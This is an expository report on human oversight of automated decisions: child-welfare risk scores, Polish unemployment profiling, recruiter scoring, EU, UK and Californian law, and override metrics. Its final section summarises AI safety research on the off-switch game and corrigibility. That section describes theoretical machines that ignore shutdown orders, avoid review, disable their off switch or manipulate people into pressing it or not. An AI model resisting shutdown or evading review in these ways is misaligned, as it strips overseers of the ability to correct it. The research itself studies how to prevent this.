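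To find out how this happened, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they had little history. Black families in the county have more of this history on average, so correcting the scores for it narrows the racial gap even when nobody intends to. Some caseworkers also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported.

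The staff often relied on facts that the score left out or underweighted. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In another the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and untreated dental problems.

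A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, since one group of children may be in greater danger. In the first analysis, the imaginary policy was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With the new data, the staff were right for 50.4% and the policy for 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Their measure counts an investigation as right if the child later enters foster care or someone soon reports the child again. But an investigation can itself lead to foster care, and these outcomes are different from the child's safety, which staff say they are trying to judge.

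### A trial with no mandatory flag

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. In the agency they studied, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings and choose roughly 30% of reports for investigation. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. They looked it up in at least 73% of decisions, and they were not required to investigate at any score.

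Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimated a 29% reduction in an earlier version of the paper.

The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of the healthier ones. They were not following the scores, since they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without the tool did. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

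The trial compared people who had the tool with people who did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how an automatic system, or a rule that forced investigations above some score, would have performed, and concluded that both would probably have done worse than workers free to use their judgement. This is some evidence against a flag like Allegheny's, but it depends on assumptions that the hospital result does not. The trial also had no known set of wrong scores, so it cannot provide a catch rate.

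The tool's effects on disparities are less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the tool, but these reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. The teams investigated significantly fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm.

Supervisors relied on the score more directly in another randomised evaluation, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. The evaluation found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. However, when a tool predicts foster care, placing more high-scoring children in care can make its predictions partly self-fulfilling.

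### Criticism and current use

Critics of the Allegheny tool object that it predicts what agencies do to families rather than abuse itself. The county has partly accepted this. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's Department of Human Services, explains that the department dropped the model that predicted new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Later versions predict only removal from the home, but the county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Removal is a decision by public authorities, so it can miss undiscovered harm and include children who could safely have stayed at home.

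Critics also say the tool penalises families for being poor, disabled or Black. The American Civil Liberties Union found that it led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. Cheng and colleagues report that the county responded to the criticism about poverty by saying that receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who received none. The county stopped using benefits data in the second version, introduced in late 2018. But one supervisor told the researchers that other records, such as those of public mental health care, may still reflect poverty.

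Some critics also fear that the county will one day let the tool decide alone, perhaps to save money. County leaders say that it never replaces staff, and the evidence on overrides so far supports them. An ethical review by two outside academics judged the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier methods, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned, found better accuracy for children whom staff chose to investigate but possibly slightly worse accuracy for the others.

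The county still uses the tool in 2026 and advises other agencies on similar ones. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article in a newsletter that campaigns against such scores, says that a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that the federal government has offered $6 million for child welfare agencies to try predictive software, including software that scores families when a report first comes in.

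## Job centres, recruiters and the legal test of meaningful intervention

Supervisors in Allegheny County lifted between a fifth and a third of their tool's mandatory flags. Job centre advisers in Poland could change what their software recommended, but they almost never did. From May 2014 to June 2019, that software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Recruiters and lenders use similar scores, and European law gives people extra rights when software alone makes decisions about them. Regulators and courts therefore have to work out when a person has really made the decision.

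### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

The Polish system scored each person on 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from registration data such as age, sex and education. An adviser interviewed the person and answered the other 16 by choosing from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions.

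Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, with more points for people the labour ministry considered harder to employ. The software added up the points on two scales, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, and weighted the totals. It then compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile.

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
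| I | People likely to find work quickly | Mainly job offers, with some extra services | 2–5% |
| II | People who needed support | The full range of programmes | About two-thirds |
| III | People facing serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | Special programmes that were rarely available | About 30% |

Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, noted in its ruling on the system that the law defined a profile as the range of help suited to a person's needs. But internal documents show that the ministry adjusted the formula to divide the unemployed in set proportions. It first aimed for 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and later for 15%, 70% and 15%. Money was scarce, and in 2011 fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people received a place on any programme.

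The cut-offs therefore reflected a decision about how many people to help, much as a release quota does in bail. An adviser could move one client from profile III to profile II but could not question the proportion of clients in each profile.

### Why advisers rarely changed a profile

Early statistics that AlgorithmWatch cites show advisers changing just under 1 in 100 profiles. Another count puts the share below 4%. Low figures like these do not prove that advisers missed errors, since the profiles may have been right, but they do limit how many errors advisers can have caught. If a share *e* of recommendations is wrong and people override a share *o*, then

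catch rate ≤ *o*/*e*,

even if every override corrects an error. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong and advisers changed 1%, they caught at most a tenth of the errors.

The true error rate is unknown, but findings by Poland's Supreme Audit Office give reason to doubt that it was low. In most of the job centres the office inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could have led to the wrong profile (Flaszyńska, 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*).

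Advisers had little time to consider each case, and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adds that advisers had little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

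Most of these obstacles were external to the adviser. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people over-rely on software and neglected the effects of policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. Training in automation bias would not help an adviser whose manager forbids overrides.

Some advisers also changed the result without an override, by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted. The system then recorded an accepted recommendation, as with the altered demand forecast in the power-plant example. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry told advisers to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from clients. The questions circulated online anyway, and Flaszyńska reports that some unemployed people deliberately answered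 their way into profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. The override rate therefore understates how much people influenced the profiles, and the records cannot show whether that influence made the profiles more accurate.

### How profiling ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court to obtain details of the system and later published the questions and scoring rules. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 87.8% said the law allowed the wrong kinds of help for each profile.

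In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal found parts of the scheme unconstitutional, mainly because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified what personal data the system could use. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped using it on 15 June. The ruling did not settle whether the advisers' power to change a profile was an adequate safeguard. Unemployed people had no right to challenge the computer's result or demand that a person reconsider it.

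Job centres kept a revised questionnaire as an optional aid, and the formula behind the two scales stayed the same. But advisers may now offer any help the law provides, whatever the answers. The reform makes the tool more like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, where no score forced an investigation.

### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

Many British employers use software that scores job applicants on how well they suit the role. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on how employers use these tools. Most of the employers believed the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, however, the evidence indicated that in practice employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful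 human involvement.

The ICO describes a manager whose software labels job candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers that the software alone rejected the red candidates, even though a person clicked the button. The same process can therefore include a real human decision to hire one candidate and an automated decision to reject another.

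An overall override rate can hide this problem. Suppose the software marks 100 of 1,000 applicants green and 900 red. A manager reads the green applications carefully and turns down 40, then rejects all 900 red applicants at a glance. The override rate is 4%, higher than in Polish job centres, but if 45 of the red applicants deserved an interview, the manager missed them all. The employer is unlikely to notice, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, just as courts never see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

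The ICO expects employers to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or to treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards. Having psychologists help design the scoring doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before anyone applies. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers and weighs them against other information, such as CVs, before deciding.

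The ICO gives no figure for how many applicants employers rejected in this way. It cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, 37% of whom reported fully automated rejections, but the survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

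The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a person in name only. If a clerk accepts every result without reading it, the organisation can still claim that Article 22 doesn't apply. The affected person then loses the right to demand human intervention because someone has supposedly intervened already. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* similarly argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up human review departments whose staff have little power.

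European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines revised in 2018, which require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides would fail this test, as would one who had the authority but read only the score.

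In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

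The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The lender could not explain how the score was produced, and SCHUFA, which could, would have fallen outside Article 22. The case concerned only credit, but the same reasoning might apply to a company that supplies recruitment scores if employers rely on them heavily.

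The judgment leaves open how to tell strong reliance from ordinary agreement. A lender might reject nearly everyone with a low score because it would have made the same decision from their accounts alone. An organisation could measure the difference as the Wisconsin bail trial did, by hiding the score from reviewers in some cases. If reviewers agreed with the score in 95% of cases when they saw it and 60% when they did not, the score would be changing many of their decisions. If they agreed in 93% of cases without seeing it, the score would be changing few.

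### The British and Californian tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new provisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It has published draft guidance on the new provisions for consultation.

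The Act also makes it easier for organisations to use automated decisions, except where these rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer with too many applications to read can therefore reject people automatically if it offers these safeguards. If it wrongly believes that its managers are making the decisions, applicants may get neither careful consideration nor the safeguards.

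California's privacy regulator has written its own definition into rules that apply to businesses' significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For human involvement to count, a person must meet three conditions:

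- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier Californian draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The final rules dropped that wording, so they are narrower than the SCHUFA test. A Californian lender could fall outside the rules if its staff study each file but still follow the score almost every time, even though an EU court might find that the same staff draw strongly on the score.

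### Article 14 clause by clause

The EU's AI Act addresses oversight through system design. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 sets the following requirements.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | Providers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
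| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. |
| 14(3) | Measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them in, identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both. |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies. |
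| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly. |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to intervene or bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button. |
| 14(5) | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, two competent people must each confirm it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. |

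The five abilities in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These clauses require conditions that make good oversight possible. They do not set a minimum catch rate or the time an overseer should have for each case, and some of the conditions may help less than they seem to. Clause (b) requires awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

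Clause (c) also depends on what kind of help the overseer gets. In another experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for imaginary patients, and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation can show the reviewer how the software reached its result without showing which factors were missing from its analysis.

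Even a well-informed overseer with authority may not want to intervene. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in personnel management and lending, giving some recommendations from a fair AI system and others recommendations from an unfair one. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Article 14 lets such people override a discriminatory recommendation, but that will not help an applicant if the overseer does not want to override it.

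The high-risk duties were due to apply to recruitment tools and similar systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

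### Measuring what reviewers catch

The EDPS sets a more demanding standard than any of these laws. In its 2025 paper, oversight is meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the system is acting autonomously and oversee it accordingly. This resembles the SCHUFA approach, although the paper offers no legal interpretation.

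The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns these ideas into questions that EU institutions can ask about their own systems. It is a voluntary self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance. The table compares it with the legal rules on the four things that oversight needs.

| Test | Authority | Information or competence | Time for review | Measured results |
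|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and 2018 guidelines | Yes | Yes | Not specified | No |
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO reads it | Yes | Yes | Not specified | No |
| California | Yes | Yes | Not specified | No |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Not specified | No |
| EDPS checklist | Yes | Yes | Maximum workload per shift | Override frequency and error detection rate |

Override frequency proves little by itself, as the earlier example of two reviewers showed. The checklist suggests it as a measure of whether an organisation takes oversight seriously, but also says that a system needing frequent intervention is defective and should not be used until the risks have been addressed. A high figure could therefore mean that the organisation takes oversight seriously or that its system is defective.

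The error detection rate is close to the catch rate. One of the checklist's two ways to estimate it is to audit a sample of decision logs, perhaps 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For a recruiter, this means checking some rejected applicants, whom managers often ignore.

Such a sample may contain few errors. If 2% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, a 10% sample contains about 20 errors. If the reviewers caught ten of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. An auditor would need a larger sample, or one focused on cases where errors are more likely, to tell a mediocre reviewer from a good one.

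The second way is to plant errors and record how accurately and quickly staff respond. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the plausible range for their catch rate narrows to about 40–60%, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The checklist partly answers Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures, because it recommends planting errors only where this would not harm anyone affected or worsen the operators' performance.

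The checklist also suggests periodically testing how staff decide without the software, which could show whether their skills are fading and whether they rely heavily on it. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends two independent reviewers. If each misses half the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. But if both see the same misleading score, they may miss the same errors, so the second reviewer may catch few additional ones.

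Staff should also be able to halt the whole system without fear of punishment if they suspect a widespread fault. Allegheny's screeners corrected individual cases, but the underlying fault remained.

### Does mandatory oversight protect faulty tools?

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that the two laws neglect the quality of human oversight and the place of overseers in an organisation's governance. Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can cause harm.

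*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys policies from around the world, and the version published in 2022 covers 41 of them. Green cites evidence suggesting that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, because governments can adopt flawed or controversial algorithms on the promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can avoid responsibility by blaming that person.

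Poland fits this account well. The ministry chose the questions, the points and the proportions, while advisers formally had the final word but feared punishment for using it. The EDPS also cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Officials were supposed to check the automated debt notices, but many sent them out without properly reviewing them because their targets were based on the number issued.

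Green's first step is too strong as a general claim. Car-parts merchants, Allegheny's screeners and the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have improved some decisions because they had useful information that the software did not give them. The serious failures in Poland and Australia are evidence against assuming that oversight works, but some agencies may be able to show that theirs does.

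Green instead proposes requiring such evidence in advance. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical support for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

A job centre could test its advisers on past cases with known errors, at a realistic pace and workload, and publish the share of errors they caught and the number of needless overrides. It might find that advisers reliably notice a missing qualification but not a badly chosen cut-off, in which case the job centre would need another way to check the cut-offs.

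A test before launch would not be enough, because Kentucky's judges followed their new tool at first but later returned to their old habits. Agencies would have to keep measuring, and the EDPS's proposed indicators could help. Legislative approval also has limits. Poland's parliament passed the law that introduced profiling, but legislators could not examine how the formula sorted people because the ministry kept it secret. A vote would protect the public better if the agency first had to publish the formula and the test results.

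Requiring evidence in advance could also delay useful tools. An agency that waited for proof would have missed the fall in children's injuries that Grimon and Mills found. A randomised trial reduces this problem because some people benefit while the agency learns whether the tool and its human oversight work.

### Keeping a right to human review

Routine approval by staff is different from a person's right to ask for a review of a decision about them. When the British government proposed removing Article 22, Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argued that the government should keep the article and interpret it to require genuine oversight, which an official who rubber-stamps a score would not provide.

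Reviewing decisions only on request has practical advantages. Affected people often know about a recent qualification or a mistake in the record, and they have a strong reason to mention it. Reviewers can also spend more time on each case. Suppose an office makes 1,000 adverse decisions, 20 of them wrong, and has 1,000 minutes for checking. If staff check every decision, they have one minute for each. If only 50 people ask for a review, staff have 20 minutes for each. If those 50 include ten of the wrongly treated people, and reviewers correct eight of their decisions, the office corrects 40% of all its errors. One-minute checks of every decision would have to correct more than eight errors to do better.

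The main weakness of relying on complaints is that some wrongly treated people never complain. In this example, ten of the 20 never asked for a review, perhaps because they did not know that software had scored them or were too ill to pursue it. Unemployed people in Poland had no right to learn how the computer had assessed them, so a right of review would have been hard to use. Organisations would still need to tell people about the score and audit some decisions that nobody contests.

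People may also want a human to answer to them even when the review is no more accurate than the software. An official can hear an objection and give reasons, and a court can examine those reasons. This supports a right of review whether or not staff are good at catching errors in bulk, and it is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. An agency could offer everyone a review on request but be barred from citing routine human approval as a safeguard until it has measured which errors its staff catch. If a review uncovers a faulty question or cut-off, the agency should also recheck every other decision it affected, including those about people who never complained.

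## The off-switch game: when leaving the last word to a person pays

Testing reviewers on known errors, as Green proposes, measures what share they catch, but an organisation still has to decide whether that is enough to make review worthwhile. So far the software has also been unable to affect whether people override it, but a more capable machine might act without asking or disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that aims to serve a person does better, by that person's standards, if it lets them decide.

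In the off-switch game, a machine has one possible action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the machine has only a probability estimate. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
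|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's answer works like free information, which cannot hurt a decision-maker who uses it well. This holds only if the answer is related to the action's value. If lightning switched off the waiting machine at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.

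Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. That is an easy standard to meet because the machine itself is so unsure. If the action were good with probability 0.95, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10*e*, so the person could err at most 5% of the time. When gains and losses are equal in size, review helps only if the person errs less often than the machine would by always acting.

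### How good a reviewer has to be

Real reviewers do not miss bad actions and refuse good ones at the same rate, and the stakes are rarely equal. Let *p* be the chance that the action is good, *G* its gain if good and *L* the loss if bad. Let *a* be the chance that the person approves a good action, and *c* the catch rate. Then

value of acting = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

value of deferring = *paG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*.

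Subtracting the first from the second shows that review beats acting unreviewed when

(1 − *p*)*cL* > *p*(1 − *a*)*G*.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when they refuse good actions. The cost of the reviewer's time also goes on the right. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed that these five numbers are enough to determine the machine's choice, however its beliefs are distributed and whatever pattern the reviewer's mistakes follow.

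Review must also beat doing nothing, which requires *paG* to exceed (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*. A reviewer whose decisions are barely related to a case's merits will rarely pass both tests. In Choi and colleagues' study, for example, about four in five recommendations were good, and the car-parts managers overrode good and bad ones about equally often. If we treat an override as a refusal, their review beats accepting everything only when the loss from a bad recommendation is more than 3.8 times the gain from a good one. When the loss is more than 4.2 times the gain, doing nothing is better than review.

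When harm is rare, the cost of the reviewer's time can determine whether review is worthwhile. Suppose one action in 1,000 would do £10,000 of damage and the reviewer catches 80% of such actions, which prevents an average of £8 of damage per action. If each review takes a minute of the reviewer's time, costing 50p, and wrongly refusing 1% of good actions worth £5 each costs another 5p, review costs 55p per action and is clearly worthwhile. If the damage were only £500, review would still cost 55p per action but would prevent only 40p of damage.

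### Why the machine has to be unsure

If the machine is certain that an action is good, *p* equals 1 and the left side of the condition is zero. The machine then gains nothing by asking, and any chance of a mistaken refusal is a reason not to ask. Sometimes this is the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

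They also study a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. Let the machine's estimate of the action's value *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and let π(*U*) be the chance that the person allows the action. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices is then

Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*),

where π′ is the slope of π and *C* is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what overrides would cost if they were random, like the lightning. The first is larger when the machine is less certain and when the person's approval responds more sharply to the action's true value.

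A machine that is too uncertain is ineffective because it cannot identify which actions are worth proposing, so designers should not make machines as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person gained most when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made the machine more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

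The game also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A machine with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### A machine that is confidently wrong

The machine uses its own estimates to decide whether to defer, and those estimates may be what needs correcting. Suppose the action in the first example is good with probability 0.6, but the machine estimates 0.99. If the person errs 10% of the time, the machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts, even though the true values are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring.

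In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed how one programming error can have this effect. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, has a machine learn what a person values from what the person does. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which. In 10% of cases, a wrong sign in the machine's reward formula makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine then expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the person says, so it takes the action and ignores an order to shut down. In half of those cases the result is −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the person can gain in all the other cases.

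Carey then makes the machine obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations. The person can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. Working machines earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the stage at which the person can stop it, if it is able to. A large reward for shutting down removes this incentive but makes working machines shut down too, so they produce nothing.

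A subtler remedy, called utility indifference, gives the machine exactly as much utility when it is shut down as it would have gained by carrying on. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's utility, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, such as parts of the shutdown hardware that the machine can reuse.

These examples show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. They support Carey's recommendation that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component rather than on all of the machine's beliefs and values being correct. In a control room, the equivalent is a breaker that works even when the dispatch software has miscalculated.

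Carey points out that a machine cannot learn the truth by watching people if its reward formula excludes the truth. Even if the right goal is among its hypotheses, one observation may not be enough to identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, and links the resulting limit on inference to incorrigibility. Suppose two goals are equally likely. Only one action is best for the first goal, but that action and another are equally good for the second. If the person takes the shared action, the machine can conclude only that the first goal has a probability of two-thirds, even though the person always chooses a best action.

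### A machine that has information the person lacks

In the original game, the person has all the information the machine has, which the earlier sections suggest is unrealistic. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side private information. They found that the machine's best policy can then be to avoid review, even when the person is perfectly rational and both sides want the same outcome.

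In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code for deleting the files suits just one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
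| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, because the worst result of running old-version code is a harmless failure.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all the relevant information the other side has, it can make every decision without loss. When neither side does, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best policy is to ask every time if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the full number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

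A fuller request can remove the conflict. If the assistant in the first example told the person which code it had, the person could approve both matching combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues show that always deferring is optimal when the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But adding only a few possible messages can make the machine defer less. Real reviewers may also lack the time to take in a complete account. The model leaves this out because it assumes that human feedback is free.

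The case for letting the machine skip review depends on the machine having the same goal as the person. An observer cannot tell whether a machine acts alone because it has better information or because its goal is wrong, much as the two operators who cut plant A looked the same. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoff in their game may not capture everything people care about, so a policy that maximises it may still be undesirable. A designer might reasonably accept a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to keep a person in charge.

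### An agent with no reason to touch the button

Work on the older problem of corrigibility does not assume the machine's goals are right. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

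"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper, expressed doubt that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a system accept correction. For example, a system that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what produces it, would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The paper also doubted that penalties for deception would work, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalty did not cover.

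Soares and colleagues therefore studied the narrower task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The obvious design gives the agent its normal reward if nobody presses the button and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that the agent is willing to give up some reward to prevent the press if the shutdown reward is too low, and to cause the press if it is too high.

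Suppose the normal task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. At a cost of 1 to its normal task, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. If shutting down earns *r*, the values are:

- leave the button alone: 5 + 0.5*r*
- make a press less likely: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*r* = 8.1 + 0.1*r*
- make a press more likely: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*r* = 0.9 + 0.9*r*.

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward *r* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation carries no penalty, *r* must be exactly 10. If the reward is too high and the agent cannot access the button, it might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

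*Corrigibility* reports no design that meets all its requirements. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved similar results for a wider class of agents, including many that do not maximise expected utility. One of his theorems concerns patience, the weight an agent gives to later outcomes. A useful agent needs patience to complete long tasks, but a more patient agent will also give up more now to control the shutdown button later. Thornley suggests looking for an assumption of the theorems that a useful agent could safely violate, but on a first look he found no clear candidate.

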